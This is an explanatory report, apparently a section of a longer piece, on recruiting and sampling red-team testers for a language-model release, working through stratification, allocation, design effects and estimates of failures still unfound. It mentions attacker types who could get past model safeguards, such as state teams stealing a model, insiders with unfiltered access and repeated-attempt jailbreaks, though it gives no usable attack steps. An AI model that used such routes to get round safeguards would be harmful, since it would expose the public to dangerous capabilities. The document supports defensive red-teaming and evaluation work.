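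### Attackers that developers cannot recruit

At least four types of attacker have no good stand-in on the rosters that developers have described.

| Attacker | Obstacle to recruitment | Possible stand-in | What the stand-in lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised fraud group | Members would expose themselves to arrest | Fraud investigators, former offenders | Current methods, stolen data and real victims to practise on |
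| State team | The work is secret and the government may be hostile | Government testers, former intelligence staff | The other state's aims, tools and budget |
| Insider | Nobody knows in advance who will abuse their access | Employees with permission to try | A motive, and the need to hide from colleagues |
| Patient group with mixed skills | Pre-release tests are too short | Small teams put together for a trial | Months of shared work and repeated failure |

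Anthropic's three-person teams come closest to a group of attackers with mixed skills. Each team had one person who knew biology, one who knew how to run an operation and one who knew how to get the most from a model. A red team made up only of biologists would have missed problems that arise when one person has to rely on another's judgement. But a real group of attackers could also test its ideas in a laboratory and learn from the failures.

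Government testers can be effective stand-ins for skilled attackers. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty in which outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking its cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, though it may have had better access than the bounty hunters. But its testers work within the law for a friendly government, so they cannot buy stolen accounts or bribe an employee, and they have no reason to steal the model. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

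Insiders are a particular problem because people who help to improve a model may have unusual access to it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms could use models without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of these vendors could not have screened out even a low-skilled threat actor. A red team that attacks only the public product would not test this route, though access alone is not evidence of misuse. Approved customers are also potential insiders. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has weaker safeguards in those fields than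 the public version.

Developers can partly make up for a stand-in's lack of time by hiring more teams. Suppose a group of attackers has a 5% chance of getting past a safeguard in any two weeks, which gives it about a 49% chance over six months. One equally skilled test team would have only a 5% chance in a two-week test, but 13 such teams working independently would have the same chance as the attackers of at least one success. This assumes that the attackers learn nothing from their failures. If they do learn, their chance of success in each two-week period rises, and a test with 13 teams that each start from scratch would underestimate the six-month risk.

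## A recruitment plan for one model release, worked with numbers

The language model imagined at the start gets 50% of its use in English, 35% in other widely used languages and 15% in low-resource languages. Its replies are unsafe 2%, 4% and 12% of the time in those groups, or 4.2% overall. Suppose its developer is preparing a release and has places for 220 testers. All figures about this developer, its testers and its costs are invented, but the formulas are standard.

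### Three written definitions

The developer starts by defining its target populations more specifically than "our users", which is too vague to recruit for. In *Items for Immediate Disclosure* (2026), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) tells researchers to state the decision rules that define a population, such as those for location, age and period.

| Population | Definition | Data source | Who is missing from the source |
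|---|---|---|---|
| Users | People aged 13 or over who will use the chatbot in its first six months | Usage records of the previous model | New users, and people who withhold their data |
| Affected people | Members of a religious minority that the model may insult or stereotype | Census, complaints | People the census missed, and people who never complain |
| Attackers | People with a chemistry or biology degree who might seek a weapon | Misuse reports, crime records | Anyone who was never caught |

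A definition of attackers needs criteria that a recruiter can check. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used coursework to define the non-experts in a study of Amazon's models. For chemical weapons, participants needed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, but could not have completed a major or minor in such a subject. For nuclear weapons, they needed no coursework and could have taken at most two courses in nuclear science. Another team could use the same rules to recruit the same kind of novice.

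### Strata and frames

The developer then divides the users into strata and recruits separately for each, so that the number of testers in a group does not depend on chance. The three language groups are the obvious strata because their unsafe rates probably differ. Adding four age bands and two sexes would produce 24 strata, and 600 conversations would average only 25 per stratum.

Stratification can also make an estimate more precise. According to Kalton, Brick and Lê in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, a sample that gives each large stratum its proportional share is never less precise than a simple random sample, and is more precise when the strata have different averages. For the imagined model, the variance falls by only 3%, so the main benefit of stratifying is having testers in every language group.

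No single sampling frame covers everyone. A crowdwork platform can supply English-speaking users quickly, and community organisations can reach Hausa speakers who have never done paid tasks online. Professional bodies include chemists and biologists, while security contests attract people who are good at jailbreaks. Some groups have no list, so recruiters need other methods to reach them.

A second frame can matter even if few people come from it. Lohr (2021), in *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world*, describes a 1997 survey of American families that reached most households by calling random telephone numbers. About 20% of families in poverty had no telephone, so the designers also sent interviewers to selected areas to find households without one. Only 1,488 of the 44,461 households came from this second sample, but including them raised the estimated share of children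 in low-income households by about 3.6 percentage points.

### People who appear in two frames

Someone who belongs to both a crowdwork platform and a community organisation has two chances of being recruited. If the developer simply pools the two samples, such people will count for too much. The statistician H. O. Hartley set out a solution in a four-page paper in 1962. He split the population into people on frame A only, people on frame B only and people on both, and combined them as follows:

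population total = A only + θ × (overlap, estimated from sample A) + (1 − θ) × (overlap, estimated from sample B) + B only

Here θ is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much each sample counts toward the estimate for the overlap. Hartley chose the value that made the final estimate most precise. A simpler choice is one half, which is the same as dividing each person's weight by the number of frames they appear in.

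Suppose the model has 10,000 Hausa-speaking users. The platform lists 3,000 of them and community organisations list 7,000, with 1,000 on both, so the two frames together cover 9,000. The developer draws 60 people at random from the platform and 140 from the organisations, and each has one conversation. Before any adjustment, each person represents 50 users.

| Frames the tester is on | Drawn from platform | Drawn from organisations | Adjusted weight | Unsafe conversations |
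|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform only | 40 | 0 | 50 | 2 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 25 | 4 |
| Organisations only | 0 | 120 | 50 | 18 |

Without the adjustment, the 200 testers would represent 10,000 people, which is 1,000 too many. With it, they represent 9,000, and the estimated unsafe rate is (2 × 50 + 4 × 25 + 18 × 50) ÷ 9,000, or 12.2%. The platform sample alone would have given 6.7%, and pooling the samples without the adjustment would have given 12.0%, so the second frame matters far more here than the adjustment. The adjustment would matter more if the overlap were larger or its members more unusual.

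Lohr's other ways to treat the overlap include screening, which means accepting people on both frames through only one of them, and relying more on the sample that gives the more precise estimate. Screening is the easiest for a red team, because the sign-up form can ask which organisations and platforms each applicant belongs to. The developer needs that information under any of these methods and cannot easily get it after the testers have left.

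Hartley's method assumes that the frames together cover the population and that the developer draws a random sample from each. The first assumption fails for the 1,000 Hausa speakers on neither frame. The second usually fails in red teaming because people volunteer, and adjusting for people listed on both frames doesn't correct for self-selection. Joseph Waksberg, who helped design the 1997 survey, advised using such schemes only when they are likely to bring a reasonably good benefit.

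### Allocating 600 conversations

The developer wants 600 conversations to estimate how often the model gives unsafe replies in ordinary use. Testers bring tasks they would give a chatbot anyway and do not try to provoke unsafe replies. They must use the release version, since Ahmad and colleagues warn that earlier versions without all the safeguards do not represent the product's safety. A developer with suitable usage records could instead rerun a random sample of past conversations, as OpenAI does, and recruit testers only for the kinds of use missing from the records.

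The error in the estimate depends on how the developer divides the conversations:

variance of the estimate = sum over strata of W² × S² ÷ n

W is now the stratum's share of use, n is its number of conversations, and S is the standard deviation within it. If a share p of replies is unsafe, S is √(p × (1 − p)). This makes S 0.14 for English, 0.20 for other widely used languages and 0.32 for low-resource languages.

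Allocating conversations in proportion to each group's share of use gives 300, 210 and 90. Neyman allocation minimises the variance of the estimate for a fixed total by making each group's number of conversations proportional to its share of use (W) times its standard deviation (S). These products are 0.070, 0.069 and 0.049, which gives about 224, 220 and 156 conversations. The low-resource group gets more than its share because its replies are harder to predict.

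The table also includes equal allocation and a compromise that Kalton and colleagues recommend when the overall figure and the separate figures matter equally. The compromise makes n proportional to √(W² + 1/H²), where H is the number of strata. The last two columns show 95% margins of error in percentage points, assuming for now that all conversations are independent.

| Allocation | English | Other widely used | Low-resource | Margin, overall rate | Margin, low-resource rate |
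|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 300 | 210 | 90 | ±1.58 | ±6.7 |
| Neyman | 224 | 220 | 156 | ±1.50 | ±5.1 |
| Compromise | 249 | 200 | 151 | ±1.50 | ±5.2 |
| Equal | 200 | 200 | 200 | ±1.52 | ±4.5 |

The choice of allocation hardly affects the overall margin. *Optimizing a mixed allocation* proves a related result, that precision changes very little near the best mixture of proportional and Neyman allocation. The low-resource margin varies more, which is a good reason to move away from proportional allocation.

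Neyman allocation also has a practical problem, because the developer has to know S before collecting the data. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that proportional allocation is best by a different criterion, a guarantee about error that requires no knowledge of variability. A pilot can supply estimates of S, but estimates from a small pilot can be badly wrong. A pilot of 20 English conversations has a 67% chance of containing no unsafe ones. The estimated S would then be zero, and a developer who applied the formula literally would hold no more conversations in English, which accounts for half of all use.

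In *TS-Neyman*, Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026) found that rules of this kind could perform more than ten times worse after small pilots. Their method adds one observation at a time. For each stratum, it draws a random value of S from the range that the data so far make plausible, then picks the stratum where another observation would help most if those values were right. A stratum with little data has a wide range, so the method keeps sampling from it. In a test on a collection of online comments, the method's error stayed within about 8% of the error achievable with perfect knowledge of S. It was also 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation.

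If S is known, adding conversations one at a time, each to the stratum where W² × S² ÷ (n × (n + 1)) is largest, gives the exact best allocation in whole numbers. *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020) credits Tommy Wright of the US Census Bureau with showing that the same calculation divides seats in the House of Representatives among the states. States are guaranteed only one seat, but *Stratified Sampling*, a set of lecture notes, requires at least two observations per stratum. The variation within a stratum can't be estimated from a single conversation.

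To account for cost, Morikawa and colleagues divide each stratum's W × S by the square root of its cost per observation. If a conversation in a low-resource language costs four times as much as any other, because the developer has to find both a speaker and a judge, the split becomes 258, 252 and 90. The higher cost removes the extra conversations that Neyman allocation gave the low-resource group.

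### Several conversations by one tester

The margins in the table are too optimistic because each tester will have several conversations. People have habits, so one person's conversations tend to resemble each other. Kalton and colleagues give a formula for the design effect, the factor by which this resemblance increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of conversations per tester. The correlation ρ is 0 if one tester's conversations are no more alike than different testers' conversations, and 1 if each tester's conversations all have the same result. With ten conversations per tester and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so 600 conversations give about as much information as 214 independent ones.

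| Testers | Conversations each | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 4.8 | 125 |
| 60 | 10 | 2.8 | 214 |
| 120 | 5 | 1.8 | 333 |
| 300 | 2 | 1.2 | 500 |
| 600 | 1 | 1.0 | 600 |

Adding testers therefore helps more than adding conversations per tester. Sixty testers could never provide more information than 300 independent conversations (60 ÷ 0.2), however many conversations each one held.

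The correlation ρ between one tester's red-teaming conversations is uncertain. In household surveys, the correlation between neighbours' answers is often below 0.05, but one person's conversations are probably more alike than neighbours' answers. Ganguli and colleagues found that Anthropic's paid testers varied widely in effectiveness, and Marx and Dunaiski found the same among their isiZulu testers. A developer can estimate ρ from a pilot in which each tester has several conversations.

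Uneven workloads make the problem worse, because the formula then needs a weighted average of b in which the busiest testers count most. In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, a small minority of workers made most of the attacks, so the simple average was 120 attacks per worker but the weighted average was at least 504. For estimating an average, the 38,961 attacks would be equivalent to at most about 380 independent ones if the correlation were 0.2, or at most about 1,500 if it were 0.05.

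Recruiting people also costs money, so the cheapest plan is rarely one conversation each. Kalton and colleagues give the best number as

b = √(C × (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ)

where C is the cost of adding a tester divided by the cost of adding a conversation. If it costs $200 to recruit and brief a tester and $20 to hold and judge a conversation, C is 10 and the best b is about six. For $24,000 the developer could have 60 testers with ten conversations each, worth 214 independent ones, or 75 testers with six each, worth 225. When the budget is fixed, the advantage of more testers is real but small.

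The developer chooses 120 testers with five conversations each. It uses Neyman allocation, rounded to whole testers, and recruits 45 for English, 44 for other widely used languages and 31 for low-resource languages. The margin of error for the overall rate is then about ±2.0 points instead of ±1.5.

### Places for discovery

The other 100 places are for people who will search for failures. Suppose each member of a group has a 5% chance of finding a particular failure. By the search formula, the group needs 59 members for a 95% chance that at least one finds it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If each member's chance is only 1%, the group needs 299.

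The developer cannot search thoroughly everywhere. If the low-resource stratum contains 20 languages, recruiting 59 speakers of each would take 1,180 people. The developer therefore searches in only one of them, Hausa, and accepts that even there it will have too few places for a 95% chance.

To divide the places, it gives each group's likeliest undiscovered failure a severity score v and estimates the chance p that one member would find it. If a group already has n testers, one more adds

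v × p × (1 − p)ⁿ

to the expected severity of what the team finds. The developer gives each place to the group where this gain is largest. The gain shrinks with every tester added to a group, so this method produces the best total, provided that the guesses are right, the testers work independently and only members of a group can find its failure.

| Group | Severity | Chance per tester | Places by gain alone | Places with a minimum of 14 | Chance of finding the failure, with the minimum |
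|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users writing in English | 1 | 10% | 6 | 14 | 77% |
| Hausa speakers | 3 | 5% | 19 | 17 | 58% |
| Members of the religious minority | 2 | 5% | 12 | 14 | 51% |
| Chemists and biologists | 10 | 2% | 63 | 55 | 67% |

The first 15 places go to chemists and biologists, and the 16th to a Hausa speaker. Specialists end up with 63 places because the failure they look for is the most severe and the hardest to find. If the developer had scored its severity 5 instead of 10, they would have received 46.

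A minimum number of testers for each group protects against bad guesses. If each tester has a 5% chance of success, 14 testers have at least an even chance that one or more of them will succeed. Here the minimum only slightly lowers the share of total severity the team can expect to find, from 65% to 64%.

The plan also needs judges from the religious minority, since Weidinger and colleagues found a clearer in-group difference in judging than in attacking. The developer hires 20 members of the minority only to judge replies, in addition to the 220 testers.

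### Dividing the budget between the two aims

Estimation requires many people who use the model as they normally would, in numbers that roughly reflect how much the model is used and how variable its replies are. For discovery, the testers should be people who keep trying after the model refuses, and such people may be rare among users.

The developer also has to keep the two sets of results separate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison between the success rate of single attempts and that of a method that made 392 attempts and kept the highest-scoring one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts. If the developer added such results to the 600 ordinary conversations, the unsafe rate would depend mostly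 on how many attempts the searchers made.

The next table shows three ways to divide the 220 places, without minimums for the discovery groups.

| Places for estimation | Margin of error for the unsafe rate | Places for discovery | Share of severity found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | ±1.6 points | 40 | 36% |
| 120 | ±2.0 points | 100 | 65% |
| 60 | ±2.8 points | 160 | 81% |

Moving 60 places from discovery to estimation would narrow the margin of error by only 0.4 points and cut the expected severity found by almost half. With 40 places, the rule would also give none to the religious minority or to ordinary users. The best division depends on what the developer will use the results to decide. Suppose it would delay the release if the unsafe rate were above 5%, and it measures a rate of 4.2%. The margin in all three plans would be too wide to tell whether the true rate is above 5%. Narrowing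 it to ±0.8 points would take about 760 testers. A developer that could rerun past conversations would do better to get its estimate that way and give most of the 120 places to discovery.

### Weighting the results

The sample of 600 over-represents low-resource languages, so about 5.3% of the conversations will be unsafe. Weighting each stratum by its share of use brings the estimate back to 4.2%.

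Weighting also costs precision when it has to repair poor recruitment. Suppose women make up 40% of users in low-resource languages, but only two of the 31 testers are women. Their ten conversations need a weight of 6.2 each, while the men's 145 get 0.64. The equivalent number of equally weighted conversations is

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

which here is about 54 out of 155. Two women would also determine 40% of the result for the stratum. Quotas during recruitment would have been much better than weights afterwards.

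Weighting cannot correct for a stratum with no testers. Suppose the 31 testers speak eight of the 20 low-resource languages, and the other 12 languages account for 3% of the model's use. The developer could group those 12 with the eight it tested and report 4.2%, which assumes that both groups have the same unsafe rate. Without that assumption, the unsafe rate in the 12 untested languages could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If the rate for the other 97% of use is 4.0%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 3.9% to 6.9%, before allowing for sampling error.

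AI-generated ratings can fill some gaps. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines weights with ratings from AI models that play the part of human raters, and its estimates can remain valid even when the weights are wrong. The method is meant for cases such as a study where busy physicians rate fewer replies than medical students do. But in a language with no human raters, the developer has no human ratings to check the AI's ratings against.

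### A disclosure table for the roster

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that organisers might disclose the model versions tested, the test dates, the topics, the testers' backgrounds and selected examples. Readers also need to know whom the recruiters could not reach. According to AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update*, members of the initiative must describe any part of the target population that their frame does not cover and estimate its size if possible. For example, a survey of all adults that uses a list of addresses may cover only 97% of the population.

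The imagined developer could publish this table.

| Group and purpose | Recruited from | People | Work | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-language users (50% of use), unsafe rate | Crowdwork platform 45 | 45 | 225 conversations | Users under 18 (8% of use); people who do no paid tasks online (size unknown) |
| Users of other widely used languages (35%), unsafe rate | Crowdwork platform 30, community organisations 14 | 44 | 220 conversations in 9 languages | Users under 18; regional dialects (size unknown) |
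| Users of low-resource languages (15%), unsafe rate | Crowdwork platform 9, community organisations 22 | 31 | 155 conversations in 8 languages | 12 languages (3% of use) |
| Ordinary users, discovery | Open call 14 | 14 | 8 hours each, in English | People who did not hear of the call |
| Hausa speakers, discovery | Community organisations 17 | 17 | 8 hours each, in Hausa | People on no organisation's list (about 30%) |
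| Religious minority, discovery | Community organisations 14 | 14 | 8 hours each, in English | Volunteers excluded to protect them from distress (3 people) |
| Religious minority, judging | Community organisations 20 | 20 | Two judges for each relevant reply | Members who do not read English |
| Chemists and biologists, discovery | Professional bodies 40, security contests 15 | 55 | 40 hours each, in English | State teams, insiders and anyone who refused or failed vetting |

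A few lines of text with the table should give the dates, the model version, the pay, the weights, any use of AI to write attacks or judge replies and, as Feffer and colleagues recommend, the instructions. Under AAPOR's rules, researchers who use volunteers or other non-random samples may publish a margin of error only if they explain the model behind it and how they checked its assumptions. Many red-team reports would break this rule. The developer can print ±2.0 points only if it explains that the figure treats the testers as a random sample of users, which they are not.

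### Gaps the developer may accept

Closing some of the gaps in the table would cost more than it is worth. If the 12 missing languages have an unsafe rate of 12%, leaving them out lowers the estimate by about 0.2 percentage points, far less than the margin of error. A thorough search in all 12 would need 708 speakers, more than three times the whole roster. Machine-translated attacks would cover part of the gap cheaply, as long as the developer reports them separately from attacks written by speakers.

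Confidentiality limits both recruitment and disclosure. If the roster included only one Hausa-speaking virologist, a table listing her separately would identify her to colleagues and possibly to people who want what she knows. The developer can combine any row with fewer than five people with another row and give the full table to an outside auditor. Feffer and colleagues found that some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse. This is reasonable for a recipe-like prompt but not for a general description of the task. Ahmad and colleagues worry that testers with research or business interests gain an unfair advantage from early access. A developer that excludes such people for this reason may lose some of the best-qualified testers, and should list the exclusion in the last column.

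Security checks are necessary for anyone who will use a version without safeguards, but they exclude people who lack documents, live in the wrong country or distrust background checks. The developer can exclude fewer people by basing each tester's checks on the access they will get. The 55 chemists and biologists test an early version that does not refuse dangerous requests, so they need full vetting, at $2,000 each. The other testers use the version that the public will get and need little more than proof that they are real people. Vetting all 220 testers would cost $440,000 instead of $110,000, and would probably drive away some of the Hausa speakers whom the community organisations found.

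## Reaching hidden groups and estimating what remains unfound

In the imagined recruitment plan, about 30% of the Hausa-speaking users are not on any community organisation's list, but the developer could still reach many of them through acquaintances who are listed. Public-health researchers often recruit this way, because nobody keeps a list of people who inject drugs or sell sex, and few would tell a stranger that they do. *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (Heckathorn, 1997) calls a population hidden when it has no sampling frame and admitting membership in public could be dangerous. Hausa speakers usually meet only the first condition, but people who ask a chatbot about their own drug use may meet both.

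### Recruiting through acquaintances

Heckathorn's method turns participants into recruiters. Gile, Beaudry and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, describe the usual steps:

1. Researchers choose between two and ten first recruits, called seeds. They look for respected people from different parts of the group.
2. They check that each seed belongs to the group, conduct the interview and ask how many other members the seed knows.
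3. They give each seed about three numbered coupons to pass to other members.
4. Anyone who brings in a coupon can take part and receives three more. Researchers pay people for taking part and again for each person they recruit.
5. Recruitment continues in waves until the sample is large enough. The coupon numbers record who recruited whom.

Well-connected people are more likely to receive a coupon, so researchers give them less weight. If d is the number of members a participant knows, then

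estimated share = (sum of 1/d over participants with the characteristic) ÷ (sum of 1/d over all participants)

Suppose 30 testers join this way. Twenty of them know 20 other members each, and four of these twenty get an unsafe reply. The other ten know five members each, and four of these ten get an unsafe reply. The raw rate is 8 out of 30, or 27%. The weighted rate is (4/20 + 4/5) ÷ (20/20 + 10/5), or 33%.

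In ordinary snowball recruitment, organisers start with whoever is convenient and invite every suitable person those recruits name. A seed (a starting recruit) with 39 friends could fill a sample of 40 in one wave. If each person could instead invite only three others, using coupons, filling it would take at least three waves, and 27 of the 40 would be friends of friends of friends. Those 27 are less likely than direct friends to resemble the seed. Coupons also mean that nobody has to give the researchers a list of names.

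A third method is to sample places and times. To find Hausa speakers, organisers might list markets, mosques and online groups, choose some hours at random for each, and approach people there. They would also ask how often each person comes, because regular visitors are more likely to be present.

| Method | How people join | Who tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Snowball | Organisers invite everyone earlier recruits name | People outside the first recruits' circles |
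| Respondent-driven | Participants pass on a few coupons | People who know few other members |
| Place and time | Organisers approach people at chosen places and hours | People who avoid those places |

### How reliable the estimates are

The weights are correct only under demanding conditions. The group's members must form one connected network of acquaintances, large compared with the sample, and any two acquaintances must be able to recruit each other. People must report their number of contacts accurately and pass coupons to those contacts at random. The recruitment chains must also run long enough that the sample no longer depends on the choice of seeds.

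Real studies often break these conditions. In a survey of men in 25 Ugandan villages, only 30% of recruits were among the contacts their recruiter had listed. Sex workers in China belong to separate tiers with different HIV rates and rarely pass coupons between tiers. Similarly, a chain that starts among students in Lagos might never reach the trader in Kano.

Gile, Johnston and Salganik (2012) examined 12 studies in the Dominican Republic in *Diagnostics for Respondent-driven Sampling*. Three of the studies missed their target size because participants could find nobody new to recruit. Across the studies, 347 of 3,866 participants said they knew more people who had already taken part than they had said they knew in total. Larger numbers are especially doubtful. Avery, Macpherson and colleagues (2021) collected data from 53 samples in *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics*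 and found that people with more than 15 contacts report the number imprecisely. Someone who knows 30 members but reports 15 gets twice the proper weight.

Goel and Salganik (2010) simulated the method on networks whose make-up they knew. The 95% confidence intervals, calculated in a common way, contained the true value only 40% to 70% of the time, according to *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (2015). *HIV Research with Men who Have Sex with Men (MSM)*, a review of recruitment methods, reports from such simulations that the variance is typically 5 to 10 times that of a simple random sample. With that much variance, 50 testers would estimate an average only as precisely as 5 to 10 testers chosen at random.

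A red team that only wants to find failures can ignore the weights. It would still benefit from the limit on invitations, because one person's friends may all try the same things.

### Which testers it could reach

Speakers of small languages are good candidates, particularly migrants who know each other. *Conflict-related violence and mental health* describes a survey of Congolese refugees in Kampala that started from just two seeds. A developer could check membership with a short conversation in the language. The main risk is running out of people to recruit, as the Dominican researchers did.

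Stigmatised users are harder to recruit this way, because the method requires them to know each other as members of the group. People who inject drugs often do, but people who talk to a chatbot about self-harm may never have told anyone, so the first recruit would have nobody to pass a coupon to. Where members do know each other, the method may suit them better than recruiting in public places. In *Burden and characteristics of HIV infection among female sex workers in Kampala*, researchers chose it over sampling at venues after interviewing eight people with local knowledge. Developers would also have to protect these recruits from distress, as they would any tester from a targeted group.

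Researchers can reach people who break the law by having participants recruit their peers. *Effectiveness of respondent-driven sampling for recruiting drug users in New York City* (2006) reports a pilot of this method, which relies on peers being better than researchers at finding and recruiting members of the group. But fear can stop recruitment, and two rounds of arrests disrupted it during a survey of men who have sex with men in Kampala. The researchers issued 1,706 coupons and got 455 back, according to *HIV Infection among Men Who Have Sex with Men in Kampala, Uganda*. At that return rate, red-team testers given three coupons each would recruit an average of 0.8 others, and a team that started with four testers would end up with only about 20.

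This method is much less promising for recruiting active criminals. A drug user who joins a health study may get a free test and treatment, but a fraud gang member who joins a red team gets only a small payment, risks arrest and exposes whoever passed on the coupon. The company would also be paying criminals to practise on its model. Someone planning a biological attack alone may know nobody else to invite. Developers therefore still need people to stand in for these attackers.

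### Estimating the failures still unfound

A developer will want to know how much its testers have missed, however it recruits them. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and need to estimate how many species they haven't seen. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied their formulas to fuzzers, programs that generate huge numbers of inputs to make software fail. He ran a fuzzer on six programs for a total of 8.2 months and found that the estimates had fairly low bias and improved as testing continued.

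Suppose a red team has recorded 400 harmful replies and sorted them into 150 kinds of failure. Sixty kinds have appeared once and 30 have appeared twice. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

chance that the next finding is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ number of findings

which is 60 ÷ 400, or 15%. To see why, take one finding out of the pile at random and look for its kind among the other 399. The search will fail if that kind appeared only once, which is true of 60 findings in 400.

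A common approximation puts the 95% interval at about 10% to 20%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds, but it is much looser. With 95% confidence, the error for N findings is at most

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(80) ÷ N)

or 26 percentage points for 400 findings. Both ranges assume that each finding is an independent draw. One tester who repeats a favourite trick breaks that assumption.

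The estimate also depends on how failures are sorted and recorded. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied it to text from language models and notes that grouping items by shared words puts paraphrases in separate groups, which inflates the number seen once. If a red team treated every differently worded insult as a new kind, the estimate would approach 100% however long it tested. If a contest pays only for the first report of each failure, testers stop reporting repeats and the organisers lose the counts they need.

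The 15% describes further work by the red team, not the experience of users. If the draws are encounters by ordinary users, the same calculation estimates the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) shows that this estimate is slightly too high on average. For example, if 600 conversations matched actual use and six kinds of failure appeared exactly once each, the estimate would be about 1%.

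Anne Chao's lower bound estimates the number of kinds still unseen:

unseen kinds ≥ (kinds seen once)² ÷ (2 × kinds seen twice)

Here it gives 60² ÷ 60 = 60, so at least 60 kinds remain unseen and the total, including the 150 already found, is at least 210. On average, the bound equals the true number when all kinds are equally easy to find. When some are much harder to find than others, the true number is higher, because very rare kinds add to the number unseen without adding much to the number seen once or twice.

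The two results help a developer decide whether to continue testing. If 60 unseen kinds share 15% of future findings, each accounts for about 0.25% of them. Another 400 findings would then reveal about 38 of the 60, which the developer can weigh against the cost.

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two separate searches. If one team finds 40 failures, another finds 50 and they have 20 in common, the estimate is

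total failures ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both = (40 × 50) ÷ 20 = 100

The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all failures, the 50 it found must come from a total of 100. The teams have found 70 different failures between them, so about 30 remain unfound. Because these numbers are small, the 95% range for the total is wide, from about 76 to 121.

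Software engineers have used this method since Eick and colleagues applied it to 13 design reviews in 1992, according to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026). But nobody knew the true number of defects, so nobody could check the estimates.

### Why the total is usually too small

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the two-team formula. For red-teaming, these are that the set of failures does not change between searches, every failure is equally easy to find, the teams work independently, and nobody mistakes one failure for another. A developer can meet the first assumption by freezing the model, but failures are almost never equally easy to find.

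Suppose a model has 200 failures, 40 easy to find and 160 hard. Each of two teams finds an easy one 80% of the time and a hard one 5% of the time. Each would find about 40 failures, with about 26 in common, so the estimated total would be 62. The developer would think the teams had found nearly all the failures when they had found about a quarter. Feffer and colleagues found that red-team crowds concentrate on topics where attacks succeed easily, which makes estimates from their results prone to this error.

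Findings overlap even more when teams have the same training. Lawrence and Giles faced this problem in 1998, when they estimated the size of the web from the overlap between six search engines. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that the pair treated their estimate as a lower bound because the engines tended to find the same pages.

Matching errors can instead make the estimate too high. If judges failed to match five of the 20 failures that both teams found, the overlap would fall to 15 and the estimate would rise from 100 to 133. False findings also raise the estimate, because a second team is unlikely to reproduce a failure that does not exist.

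No published red team of a language model appears to have used any of these three estimates, but researchers have applied them to related problems. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites a use of capture–recapture to judge the completeness of security audits by language models, and notes that the method is known to fail when the lists are not independent. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing to conditions that a machine-learning system may encounter in use but has too little data about. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a version of Good–Turing to estimate how many theorems and diseases are encoded in a language model but have not appeared in its output.

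Even a request that usually fails to produce a harmful reply has some probability of producing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that the highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of requests grows, so a developer can use a small test to forecast how high they will be in a much larger set of the same sort of requests.

All these estimates cover only failures that the testers could find. Böhme's formulas cover only failures within the fuzzer's search space. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the Good–Turing estimate of remaining risk to attackers with no more resources than the tester. If a model has 100 failures that English speakers could find and another 40 that appear only in idiomatic Hausa, two English-speaking teams will estimate a total of 100 at best. Further testing by the same people would bring the number found closer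 to 100 and make the search look nearly complete.

### Adding a group that was missing

A developer can test for this gap directly by recruiting a few people from an omitted group and counting the failures they find that the original testers missed. The new testers should get the same hours, instructions and model version as the original ones. Judges who know the new testers' language then describe each failure in English, and someone who does not know which group found it decides whether it matches a known kind of failure.

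Any extra testers would probably find something new, so the developer also needs a comparison. The best comparison is an equal number of extra testers from the original frame. If the developer can't afford them, it can use the Good–Turing estimate instead.

The added group can be small. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, each participant averaged 2.6 successful attacks in a 45-minute session. At that rate, 20 Hausa speakers would produce about 50 findings. If they were no different from the original roster, about 15% of those findings, seven or eight, would be of new kinds. Even if the original roster's true rate were 20%, the top of the earlier range, chance would produce 20 or more such findings only about once in 1,000 tries. That calculation treats the findings as independent, so such a result would be weaker evidence that the groups differ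 if two or three people had made most of the findings.

English speakers could then try to reproduce the new failures in English. This would separate the failures that the original participants needed Hausa to find from those they could have found in English but did not think to look for.

If none of the 50 findings were new, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of findings from such a group would be new. This is good evidence about those 20 people and others like them, but if they all came from one student association, it would provide little evidence about traders in Kano.

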